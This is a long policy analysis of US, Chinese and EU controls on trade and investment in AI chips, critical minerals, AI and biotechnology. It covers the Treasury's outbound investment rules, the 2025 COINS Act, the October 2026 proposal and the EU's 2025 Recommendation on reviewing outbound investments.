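China responded to the US chip rules by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. It announced controls on graphite for batteries on 20 October 2023, three days after the US revised its chip rule. China then banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after the US announced controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools.

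The direct damage has been modest. In 2024 the US Geological Survey modelled a complete ban on gallium and germanium and estimated that it would cut American output by $3.4 billion and more than double the price of gallium. Traders also evaded the ban, as chip smugglers had. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply, although neither country mines much of it.

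Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, gave China more leverage. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with the Trump administration, China required licences to export seven of them, and some American and European carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. In October 2025 it announced a much wider system that closely copied American methods. A product made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or if the manufacturer had used certain Chinese technology. China would review applications for use in advanced chips case by case.

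In a trade deal a month later, the United States suspended its restrictions on subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended the October system for a year, along with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China had thus used its mineral controls to obtain a relaxation of American export controls, after three years of diplomatic protest had failed to do so.

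## US limits on investment in Chinese AI, and their extension to biotechnology

Americans can help Chinese AI companies by financing them as well as by selling them chips. From 2015 to 2021, American investors took part in 401 funding deals for Chinese AI companies, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Those deals raised $40 billion, some of it from the Americans' co-investors. That was more than a third of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

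The Treasury's 2024 outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, prohibits American investment in some Chinese AI companies and requires Americans to report their investments in others. It doesn't cover biotechnology. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a replacement that would ban investment in nearly all Chinese AI development and in much of Chinese biotechnology, but the 2024 rule still applies.

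### From the order of August 2023 to the final rule

In Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, Biden (2023) declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance or cyber operations. The order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. It required the Treasury to write rules for three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI.

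China did not lack capital, and the order targeted the advice and contacts that come with US investment, which it calls "intangible benefits", more than the money itself.

Some members of Congress had sought to address the security effects of US investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Bills introduced from 2021 would have set up a committee to review individual deals, as CFIUS does for foreign purchases in the United States. The Treasury does not approve deals in advance, so "reverse CFIUS", a name people still use for its programme, is misleading. Investors decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither, and are liable if they get it wrong.

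In its first ideas, published on the day of the order, the Treasury proposed to judge AI companies only by what their systems were for. Its full proposal, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (June 2024), added training compute as a second test but left the thresholds open. LexBlog lists 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations among the levels being considered. The Treasury set the thresholds in the final rule of 28 October 2024.

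### How an investor classifies a deal

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $20 million for 5% of an AI start-up in Beijing. Under the final rule, which WilmerHale (2024) compares with the June proposal, the fund has to answer five questions.

The first question is whether the fund is a US person. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The Californian fund qualifies. It could not avoid the rule by investing through a subsidiary in Singapore, because a US parent must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making prohibited investments, and must report their notifiable ones. An American senior manager at a foreign fund may not direct it into a deal that would be prohibited for a US person, but can comply by taking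 no part in the decision.

Next, the fund has to find out whether the start-up is a "covered foreign person". A company qualifies if it has a sufficient link to China and does something on the rule's list of activities, such as developing certain AI systems. It has the link if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, if it is organised under Chinese law, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board seats. A holding company elsewhere can also qualify if it has a stake in such Chinese businesses and they account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

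The fund then checks whether the rule covers the type of deal. The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares or that give the lender a say in management, joint ventures, and new factories or offices that will carry out a listed activity. It also covers an American's stake in a foreign fund if the American knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, and the fund then does so. It does not cover ordinary bank loans, sales of goods or technology licences. The exclusion of licences became important for drug companies in 2026.

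Some deals of a covered type are exempt. The main exceptions are:

- publicly traded shares, and mutual or index funds, as long as the investor gets no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder
- passive stakes in a fund of up to $2 million, or larger ones if the fund promises in the contract not to use the money for covered deals
- complete buyouts that leave no Chinese owner
- money that the investor had already committed before 2 January 2025.

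An American barred from joining a Chinese start-up's funding round can still buy its shares once it lists in Hong Kong. The Treasury reasons that investors who buy on a stock exchange don't bring the company advice or contacts.

The last step is to decide whether the deal is prohibited or notifiable. For AI this depends on the intended use, the training compute and whether the company is on a US restricted list.

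| Test | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The company designs the system only for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intends it for one of these | The system suits one of those uses among others, or the company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
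| Restricted lists | The company does anything the rule covers and is on the Entity List or one of several similar lists | |

The threshold for prohibition is lower for models trained mainly on biological data. If a system meets none of the tests, the investor may proceed without reporting the investment. A company that only adapts someone else's model for internal use does not count as a developer, unless that use is sensitive.

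Chinese companies don't always tell investors how they trained a model or who uses it. The rule therefore applies to what an investor knows or has reason to know, and investors are expected to make a "reasonable and diligent" inquiry before the deal. They should ask the company direct questions, check public sources and try to get written assurances. An investor that does not ask cannot later rely on its ignorance.

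### A model the size of DeepSeek-V3

Suppose the Beijing start-up has trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. That model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

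This is 33 times the threshold for notification and a third of the threshold for prohibition. If compute is the only criterion, the fund may invest but must report the deal.

If the fund used the total number of parameters, it would wrongly estimate about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold for a ban. It can check its estimate against the hardware. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of chip time for the main training run. If the chips performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each averaged about 340 trillion a second, which is a realistic rate at roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed at 16 bits. The larger figure would require each chip to run at more than six times that maximum.

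Other leading Chinese models of 2025 were in the same range. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's largest openly released Qwen3 model, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 4.8 × 10^24. All three models fell below the compute limit for a ban, although they were among the best open models in the world. If the Treasury had set the limit at 10^24, all three would have exceeded it. The notification threshold is low enough that a company crosses it by training a model of 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, which was already modest in 2024.

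So in its first year, the ban on AI investment depended mostly on the other two tests. The ban would prohibit an investment in our start-up if the company intended the model for the Chinese army, or if BIS had put it on the Entity List.

### Notices and penalties

An investor files the notice through a Treasury website within 30 days after completing the deal. If it learns only later that the deal was covered, the 30 days run from then. The notice must set out:

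- who the investor and the Chinese company are, and who owns them
- the value of the deal, the date and the business reason for it
- the shares, votes, board seats and other rights that the investor gets
- which listed activity the company carries out, and the known users and uses of its products
- what the investor did to check these facts.

A senior officer must certify that the notice is accurate, and the Treasury may then ask questions. The investor must keep the records for ten years.

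The emergency powers law of 1977 sets the penalties. In 2025 the maximum civil fine was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, which would be $40 million for the $20 million stake. A deliberate violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Treasury can also make an investor sell a prohibited stake. For a venture fund, that might be worse than the fine, because few buyers would want the stake.

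The Treasury issued the programme's first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, as Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* reports. Amidi, LLC had to pay $200,000, which is small compared with the legal maximum but shows that the Treasury is willing to fine investors.

### Why the rule left out biotechnology

Biden gave no reason in the order for omitting biotechnology, although Sullivan's speech and the CFIUS order, both from September 2022, had included it. The Treasury could not have added it on its own, because Biden's order limited the rule to technologies in the three named sectors. The Treasury repeated that limit in the preamble to the final rule.

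One explanation is the order's legal argument. Biden had to find that American investment was contributing to an emergency, and he based that finding on what the technologies could do for an adversary's military, spies and hackers. This is easier to argue for chips or for AI that picks out targets than for a company developing a cancer drug, even if some of the company's methods could also serve a weapons programme.

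Another reason for the earlier reluctance, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, was that the government did not know how to define a sensitive biotechnology investment or find technical "chokepoints" like those in semiconductors. Cell lines and gene-editing methods have no measure comparable to a chip's published speed.

In comments on the June 2024 proposal, businesses pressed hard for narrow definitions even where numerical thresholds were available. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, asked the Treasury to narrow its definition of an AI system by dropping the part that covers any software, hardware or tool "operating in whole or in part" with AI (USCBC 2024). The biotechnology and venture capital associations had made similar objections to BIS in 2018, and would probably repeat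 them if the Treasury proposed a rule for their industry.

The final rule nevertheless mentions biology in two places, both connected to AI. It sets a lower compute limit for biological models, and its list of military uses includes the design of biological weapons. An American could freely finance a Chinese company that grew viruses for vaccines, but not one that developed an AI system to design a viral weapon.

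### About 100 notices, and an earlier slump

The US Treasury says in its proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) that it received approximately 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the programme, or about five a month. They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned semiconductors and AI, two of the largest technology industries in China.

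The number does not include deals that investors dropped because of the rule or made in violation of it, because investors file nothing in either case. The Treasury says it has also been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited, or that investors should have reported but did not.

American venture investment in China had collapsed before the US restricted it. According to the data company PitchBook, deals with US venture investors fell about 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. They totaled only $1.2 billion in 2023 by the time Biden signed his order that August. The rule took effect 17 months later, so it cannot have caused the fall.

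Beijing's policy is a better explanation. From late 2020 the Chinese government stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant, fined or investigated other internet companies, and made it harder for companies to list abroad, which is how venture funds usually get their money back. Lengthy Covid lockdowns and a property crisis followed. Foreign investors not bound by American rules also pulled back. The Japanese company SoftBank said in August 2021 that it would hold back from new Chinese investments until the regulatory campaign became clearer.

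Fear of American rules may have added to the fall in investment. Congress had been considering bills to control outbound investment since 2021, and in the summer of 2023 a House committee began investigating several American venture firms. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business, and GGV Capital did the same in September. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the coming rule and how much to poor returns.

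The rule has probably had more effect since 2025, by keeping American funds away after DeepSeek's success that January revived interest in Chinese AI. In an earlier period, those funds would have competed to invest. But Chinese AI companies have raised money elsewhere. Zhipu, a leading model developer, raised funds from several Chinese city governments in 2025, while Alibaba and Tencent have financed other companies. The rule has therefore deprived these companies of American advice and contacts more than of capital, which is roughly what the order set out to do.

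The American venture firm Benchmark's 2025 investment in Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders had started and that moved to Singapore, exposed a weakness in the definitions. Rhodium Group says that after the move, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment. Manus also built its product on other companies' models, so it was arguable whether it "developed" a covered AI system.

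### The COINS Act of December 2025

On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence law. The act gives the programme a permanent basis in the Defense Production Act. Previously, the programme depended on a national emergency that the president had to renew every year and that a successor could have ended without Congress.

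The act largely keeps the existing bans and reporting duties, and most of the exceptions and penalties, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Investors will be able to ask the Treasury for an advisory opinion on a planned deal. Congress also authorised $150 million for the programme, against a request of less than $10 million, which suggests it expects much more enforcement.

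Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) finds that the act adds two technologies to those covered by the older programme: high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, such as very fast missiles. The act also adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries of concern. Biotechnology is still not on the list of technologies, but the Treasury Secretary can add others after consulting committees of Congress and inviting public comment. Secretary Scott Bessent used that power ten months later.

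None of this takes effect until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027.

### The proposal of October 2026: a ban on AI investment

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026, and comments close on 7 December. The new rules would not apply to deals that investors have already made, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

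For AI, the proposal drops both the use test and the compute test. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that investors could not put money into any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", or "SI system". In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but here it is President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Associated Press, 2026). The ban would therefore cover almost all AI development by these companies, which is far more than the usual meaning of the term suggests.

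Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The table below applies that reading to five imaginary Chinese companies. In each case, the investor wants to buy new shares, and the company has no military customers and is not on a restricted list.

| Company | Rule of 2024 | Proposal of 2026 |
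|---|---|---|
| Beijing laboratory with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Shenzhen maker of AI-controlled warehouse robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Shanghai start-up that trains a small model, with 10^22 operations, to read X-rays | No duty | Prohibited |
| Suzhou company that makes antibodies for cancer treatment | No duty | Prohibited |
| Company that uses microbes to make jet fuel | No duty | Prohibited |

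The definition is broad enough to cover the X-ray start-up, whose model used a thousandth of the compute that triggers the present ban and has no obvious military value. The wording that the US-China Business Council criticised in 2024 did little harm then, because the rules imposed no obligations unless a product containing AI also met a use or compute test. Without those tests, whether an investment is legal depends on the definition alone.

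The Treasury has good reasons to abandon the old thresholds. According to Rhodium Group, it has accepted that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The three Chinese models of 2025 support this, since all were highly capable but below the limit for a ban. A flat prohibition is also much easier to apply, because investors would not need to estimate training compute. But lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 or 10^23 would have fit the threat better than the flat prohibition the Treasury has proposed, because it would have covered the leading laboratories without also covering the makers of X-ray software.

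The other changes make the programme harder to avoid:

- A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management, by contract or otherwise, and its main place of business would be where it does most of its work. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to the Manus case. It would also bring in many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.
- American executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct. At present they only have to keep out of prohibited ones.
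- A notifiable deal would become a prohibited one if the Chinese company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or on a list of biotechnology companies of concern that the government is still preparing.
- The bans on chip investment would extend to high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and optical parts for data centres. Investors would have to report deals with makers of any other chip, however old its design.

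BIS has approved large sales of AI chips to Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list. Under the proposal, an American chip company could keep selling to Tencent with a licence, but an American fund could not take a private stake in a Tencent subsidiary that makes chips of any kind. Rhodium Group sees the proposal as a sign of limits to how far the administration will trade away technology controls in its dealings with Beijing. It may equally be a sign that the Treasury and the Commerce Department have different policies.

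Reports differ on how the rule would treat small investments. Wiseman and Tang write that it would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says the exception removes the duty to notify but not the bans. If that is correct, an American who bought $10,000 of shares in a friend's robotics company in Shenzhen would be breaking the law.

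### The proposal of October 2026: biotechnology

*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs (2026)*, which reproduces the substance of the Treasury's announcement, lists the act's five sectors and says the Secretary has added biotechnology as a sixth. The rule would prohibit investment in all the listed biotechnology activities. WilmerHale and Rhodium Group between them describe the following groups of activities.

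| Activity of the Chinese company | Example |
|---|---|
| Using a biological system to make or modify controlled pathogens and toxins, or new ones that can cause disease or damage food, materials or the environment | Altering a virus that is on a US control list |
| The same for explosives, propellants and their ingredients | Microbes that produce a component of rocket fuel |
| The same for new or high-performance materials | Protective coatings, self-repairing materials, biosensors |
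| The same for medicines and the means of delivering them | Vaccines, antibodies, cell and gene therapies |
| The same for biofuels | Diesel from algae |
| Developing or producing brain-computer interfaces, with or without surgery, and their software | A headset that lets a paralysed person move a cursor |
| Developing or producing biomanufacturing equipment covered by certain export control entries | Fermenters |
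| Developing or producing laboratory technology | DNA sequencers, bioinformatics tools, laboratory robots |

Only the first group is mainly about biological weapons. For that group, the Treasury relies on existing lists, such as the US lists of dangerous human, animal and plant pathogens. For equipment, it likewise refers to entries on the Commerce Control List. Rhodium Group points out that it sets no technical parameters for most of the rest. Sensitive biotechnology has long been hard to define, and the government has dealt with this mainly by not trying to separate it from ordinary biotechnology.

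The medicines group is the most important commercially. China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, mentions small-molecule drugs, vaccines, blood products, gene therapies and antibodies. Almost every modern drug company probably makes at least one of these. The ban may have a gap, because it applies to companies that use a biological system, or a component of one, to produce or modify the drug. It clearly covers antibodies, which manufacturers grow in living cells. But chemists can make many ordinary pills without any biological step, and a company that produces only those could argue that it is outside the rule. That argument would often fail, because enzymes are components of biological systems and are common in drug manufacturing.

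According to Wiley, the Treasury gives four reasons for the ban: the spread of biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, the security of American supply chains, and the risk that adversaries will develop advanced technologies with military or surveillance uses. The concern about supply chains was not part of Biden's order and explains why the list includes vaccines and biofuels, which have little to do with weapons. Wiley also notes that Trump had already told the Treasury, in a policy memorandum of February 2025, to consider adding biotechnology.

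The government has proposed to ban biotechnology investments without first requiring investors to report them, which surprised specialists. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start with a notification requirement, so that it could learn about the risks, and to prohibit investment in at most a few areas with clear military uses. There was a good case for that approach, because the Treasury has about 100 notices on chips and AI but none on biotechnology, where no one has had to file any. The proposal also departs from the common reading of 2023 and 2024, which implied that the government would now be gathering that information.

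### Why drug licences are exempt

Large Western drug companies mostly get access to Chinese medicines by buying licences to develop and sell them outside China, without taking shares in the Chinese companies. Barrie (2026), in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*, reports that such deals would stay legal. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, writes that drug company deal-makers can feel some relief.

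The exemption follows from the programme's design, which has always been about ownership and influence. It also protects a trade American companies now depend on. By one industry estimate, almost a third of the experimental drugs that large companies licensed in 2024 came from China. A ban would have left American companies with fewer drugs to develop, while their European competitors kept licensing Chinese ones.

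Deals that combine a licence with shares are in a different position. In the "NewCo" model, a Chinese company transfers the foreign rights to a drug to a new company outside China, keeps a stake in it, and lets foreign investors pay for the clinical trials. In May 2024, the Chinese drugmaker Hengrui licensed a group of obesity and diabetes drugs to a new American company, later called Kailera, and took 19.9% of its shares. Bain Capital and other American investors put in $400 million. The proposal would not undo that deal, but Barrie expects it to affect similar new ones. Whether a NewCo is covered would presumably depend on how much control the Chinese partner keeps and whether the arrangement counts as a joint venture.

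Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact* quotes people in the Chinese industry who also expect ordinary licensing to continue and NewCos to suffer. Companies will probably turn some share deals into licences. Chinese laboratories would still receive American money, but American investors would own less of what the laboratories produce.

### Arguments for and against the proposal

The proposal's supporters in Congress mostly talk about where America gets its medicines. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, calls the proposal a step towards medicines that are "researched, developed, and made in America". He objects to American companies building up China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home stand empty. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense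 of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, gave Wiseman and Tang the security argument that capital can speed up the development of military technology as much as technology transfer can.

Former senator Roy Blunt (2026) argues in *Trump's latest China crackdown puts American lives on the line* that the ban could hurt American biotechnology far more than China's. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2026), which campaigns for strong patent rights, supports the security aim but warns of unintended consequences for American biotechnology companies. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) write in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that Western drug companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in Chinese biotechnology to fill their product pipelines.

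Moolenaar's argument is hard to reconcile with the exemption for licences. If the aim is to stop American money from supporting Chinese drug research, the proposal still allows licensing, the main way that money reaches it. If the aim is to bring research back to the United States, a ban on buying shares does little, because an investor who can't fund a company in Suzhou may fund one in Basel instead. Singleton's argument is sounder, but it justifies a ban only on investment in pathogen research, explosives and perhaps some laboratory equipment, not in vaccines and algae.

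The critics have a weaker case on AI. American venture funds had largely left the sector by 2023, so a complete ban would cost them relatively little, and the existing thresholds miss some of China's best models. A ban would mainly hurt investors in harmless products that happen to contain AI, and the Treasury could reduce that harm by restoring a low compute threshold.

According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury also worries that European drug companies and funds could take the deals that Americans have to refuse. Rhodium Group expects the administration to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal is "just the first step in a fairly long process". After comments close, the Treasury will have a little over three months to decide how much of the biotechnology ban to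 keep.

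## EU risk assessments and the review of outbound investment

The United States took 17 months to turn President Biden's order on investment in China into a binding rule. During that time, the European Union consulted on which investments its governments should study. The EU assesses the risks of a technology, then collects data on deals, and only then decides whether it needs a rule. By December 2026 the European Commission had not proposed any control on outbound investment, and it had dropped biotechnology from the data collection, except for some AI models.

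### The strategy of June 2023

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the European Economic Security Strategy on 20 June 2023. As the Council of the EU's *European economic security* sets out, the strategy distinguishes four types of risk:

- weak supply chains, including those for energy
- physical and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure
- the leakage of sensitive technology
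- economic coercion, in which another country exploits Europe's dependence on it.

The strategy committed the Commission to listing the technologies most important to economic security and proposing which of them it should assess with the member states by the end of 2023. It imposed no duties on companies. All the EU's work on outbound investment in AI and biotechnology comes under the third risk, technology leakage.

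### Ten critical technologies, four assessments

The list followed on 3 October 2023, in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023). It has ten areas. Six of them, including space, energy, robotics and advanced materials, could wait. The other four were advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies, which the Commission considered "highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks" of leakage. It applied three criteria:

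- whether the technology could transform whole sectors or make them much more efficient
- whether it could advance both civil and military capabilities
- whether someone could use it to violate human rights.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) gives examples for each area. Under AI it lists high-performance computing, cloud and edge computing, data analytics, computer vision, language processing and object recognition. Under biotechnologies it lists techniques of genetic modification, new genomic techniques (mainly newer forms of gene editing), synthetic biology and gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. The lists are not exhaustive, but neither includes AI models that design proteins.

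In October 2023, the EU ranked biotechnology equally with AI. The Commission was concerned that someone could use biotechnology to genetically engineer a pathogen or modify microbes to produce a harmful compound. For AI, it referred more generally to dual-use applications and to decisions based on large amounts of data.

Member states and the Commission were to assess the four areas together. For each one they had to identify the main threats and who was behind them, estimate how likely the damage was and how serious it would be for the EU, map the supply chain, including any present or future chokepoints, and establish where Europe was ahead. They could concentrate on the most relevant parts of a field, and the assessments were not to be about any particular country. In the European Commission's *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023),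 Commissioner Thierry Breton said that "Europe is adapting to the new geopolitical realities". In the same press release, the Commission said that nobody should predict the results of the assessments or infer from the list which measures would follow, if any.

### The unpublished results

The Commission had allowed less than three months for the assessments, but they took longer. In January 2024 it described them as under way, and a year later it still wrote that their results "will inform" its policy on outbound investment. It did not state that it had assessed all four technologies until December 2025, in a communication on economic security.

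The Commission does not appear to have published the findings of any of the risk assessments. The Recommendation allowed for this by saying the final document would be "classified appropriately" and letting contributors ask for confidentiality. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of Europe's chokepoints would be useful to the governments the assessments are meant to guard against. But the Commission could have published a summary without that detail. Outsiders cannot tell whether the biotechnology assessment found little risk of technology leakage, found a risk that investment controls would not reduce, or was too vague to support any decision.

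### The white paper of January 2024

The European Commission began work on outbound investment before it had finished the risk assessments. It set up an expert group with the member states in July 2023 and published its *White Paper on Outbound Investments* on 24 January 2024.

The white paper treats outbound investment mainly as a possible way around existing controls. Suppose a Chinese company wants the technology of a German chip designer. The German government can stop it from buying the designer, and may refuse a licence if the designer wants to export controlled know-how. But the two companies could set up a joint venture in China, with the designer contributing its engineers and methods. If that know-how is not on a control list, Germany might never learn of the deal. The American order focused more on the advice and contacts that investors bring to a Chinese company, while the EU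 was at least as worried about companies taking their own technology abroad.

Nobody knew how often this happened. The Commission had bought commercial data on deals from 2013 to 2022, which showed about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions outside the EU, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, and 26,000 venture capital deals. The United States and the United Kingdom received about 70% of the capital. These figures have serious gaps:

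- Only half the mergers and acquisitions had a known value.
- For venture capital, the data gave the size of the whole funding round, even if the European investor had contributed only a little.
- New factories and subsidiaries were missing altogether, although European companies have built many in China.
- The industry categories in official and commercial statistics were too old or too broad to pick out fields such as AI.

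Even the venture capital total is doubtful. The white paper gives €408 million for 26,000 deals, or less than €16,000 each, so the Commission probably meant billions.

Member states could not fill the gaps either, because they did not systematically review outbound investments. Spain keeps a statistical register of investments abroad, Germany and Austria learn about some investments when they guarantee them, and Italy can screen a few types for security reasons. Several member states acknowledged that they might be overlooking risks.

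The Commission therefore proposed that member states monitor deals in all four priority technologies, including biotechnology, for a year and review deals made since 1 January 2019. Monitoring would cover acquisitions, mergers, new subsidiaries, joint ventures, venture capital and transfers of assets such as patents or know-how, but not purely financial stakes. Governments could also choose to monitor research partnerships and specialists moving to jobs abroad. The Commission planned to adopt a recommendation in summer 2024, complete the monitoring a year later and decide on any policy response in autumn 2025.

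### What governments and industry replied

The consultation ran until 17 April 2024 and drew just over 50 responses. According to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Businesses in Favor of Narrow Outbound Investment Monitoring, Commission Says* (2024), 35 came from companies or business associations and only three from public authorities, although member states could also give their views in the expert group.

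Accounts conflict on what industry wanted. Export Compliance Daily, which relies on the Commission's own summary, reports that most of the businesses that answered the question supported monitoring in all four technologies. Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments* found that the roughly 15 business associations it counted agreed unanimously that monitoring would do no good. Both accounts can be right, because the associations wrote position papers on the whole idea, while the questionnaire asked about its details. The Commission also admitted that a "very high" number of respondents gave no clear answer to some of its questions, so the support it found was rather thin.

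The German associations were among the most hostile to screening. The digital industry association Bitkom warned in *On the European monitoring of outbound investments* (2024) that screening would create more bureaucracy, and noted that German businesses had invested €169 billion abroad in 2022. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, understood the wish for more analysis but doubted that screening would add anything to sanctions and export controls. In *EU-Weißbuch Outbound Investment* (2024), the chemical industry association VCI rejected state controls on investment abroad. Other companies wanted any reporting to be voluntary, and financial firms asked for wide exceptions for funds.

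According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU Commission takes cautious steps towards Screening of Outbound Investments*, some public authorities wanted to go further than the Commission and suggested eventually covering all ten critical technologies. But several thought it practically impossible to review deals completed years before. Businesses objected strongly to any monitoring of research partnerships and specialists' career moves, since they depend on hiring across borders.

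### The Recommendation of January 2025

The Commission adopted a narrower version on 15 January 2025, about six months late.

| | White paper, January 2024 | Recommendation, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Semiconductors, AI, quantum, biotechnology | Semiconductors, AI, quantum |
| Past deals | Since 1 January 2019 | Since 1 January 2021, or earlier if a deal causes particular concern |
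| Research partnerships and movement of specialists | Optional | Only where they are part of an investment |
| Time for the work | 12 months | Progress update by 15 July 2025, full report by 30 June 2026 |
| Decision on further measures | Autumn 2025 | No date |

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* lets each member state decide whether companies must supply information or may do so voluntarily. The state should find out who owns the companies involved, what the deal is worth, which technologies it concerns, and whether it includes research contracts, licences or transfers of key staff. It should also ask whether the investor received public money to develop the technology. It then judges the risk case by case, considering, for instance, how mature the technology is and whether the other country already has it.

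The three technologies are defined very differently. The semiconductor category covers all chips, old or new, along with design software, factory equipment and specialty chemicals. It would therefore include the Chongqing joint venture to make power chips for electric cars, which Dutch-registered STMicroelectronics announced with the Chinese company Sanan in June 2023.

The AI category is much narrower. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or molecular designs, and only if the system meets one of these conditions:

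- Its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.
- Its developer trained it largely on biological or genomic data, or designed it for use in biotechnology, space or defence.

Computer vision and object recognition were in the 2023 annex, but a company that develops software to recognise faces in a crowd would probably now be outside the review, because such software is not generative. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's criterion about human rights.

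The compute threshold of 10^25 operations is also too high for its purpose. The 2024 US rule prohibits investment above that level and requires investors to report deals from a hundredth of it, whereas the EU uses it to decide which deals to look at. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest open Qwen3 model all fell below the threshold, so a European fund could have invested in any of their developers without the compute test bringing the deal under review. Most of the models known to exceed the threshold at the time were American, so the test was more likely to cover a European stake in a Californian laboratory than in a Chinese one.

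### Why biotechnology dropped out

The official explanation is in a single recital of the Recommendation. The Commission cites its work with the expert group, the replies to the consultation and the burden on governments and businesses, and concludes that semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies are likely to pose the greatest risk of leakage through outbound investment. The Commission does not explain why biotechnology poses less risk. A Dutch government note published by the country's parliament, the Staten-Generaal, also says that the replies and the expert group's discussions influenced the final text.

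The replies do little to explain why biotechnology was left out. Most businesses that answered the question accepted monitoring of biotechnology, and some authorities wanted to add more technologies. DIHK, which opposes broad controls, lists biotechnology in a later paper with semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies as a sensitive field on which a focused policy could concentrate. Neither the replies nor the recital shows a campaign aimed at biotechnology in particular.

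A more plausible motive for dropping biotechnology was to cut the workload. Member states had no system for reviewing outbound deals, and biotechnology would have added a large field with no clear boundary between medicines and security risks. The law firm A&O Shearman suggests another motive in *European Commission urges member states to review outbound investments*, which notes that the change apparently mirrors the scope of the US programme. The American rule was final by then and covered the same three technologies. But the Commission was not simply following the United States from the start, because its white paper included biotechnology five months after Biden's order had left it out. Once the American rule was settled, the Commission may have seen less reason to be the only one asking about biotechnology.

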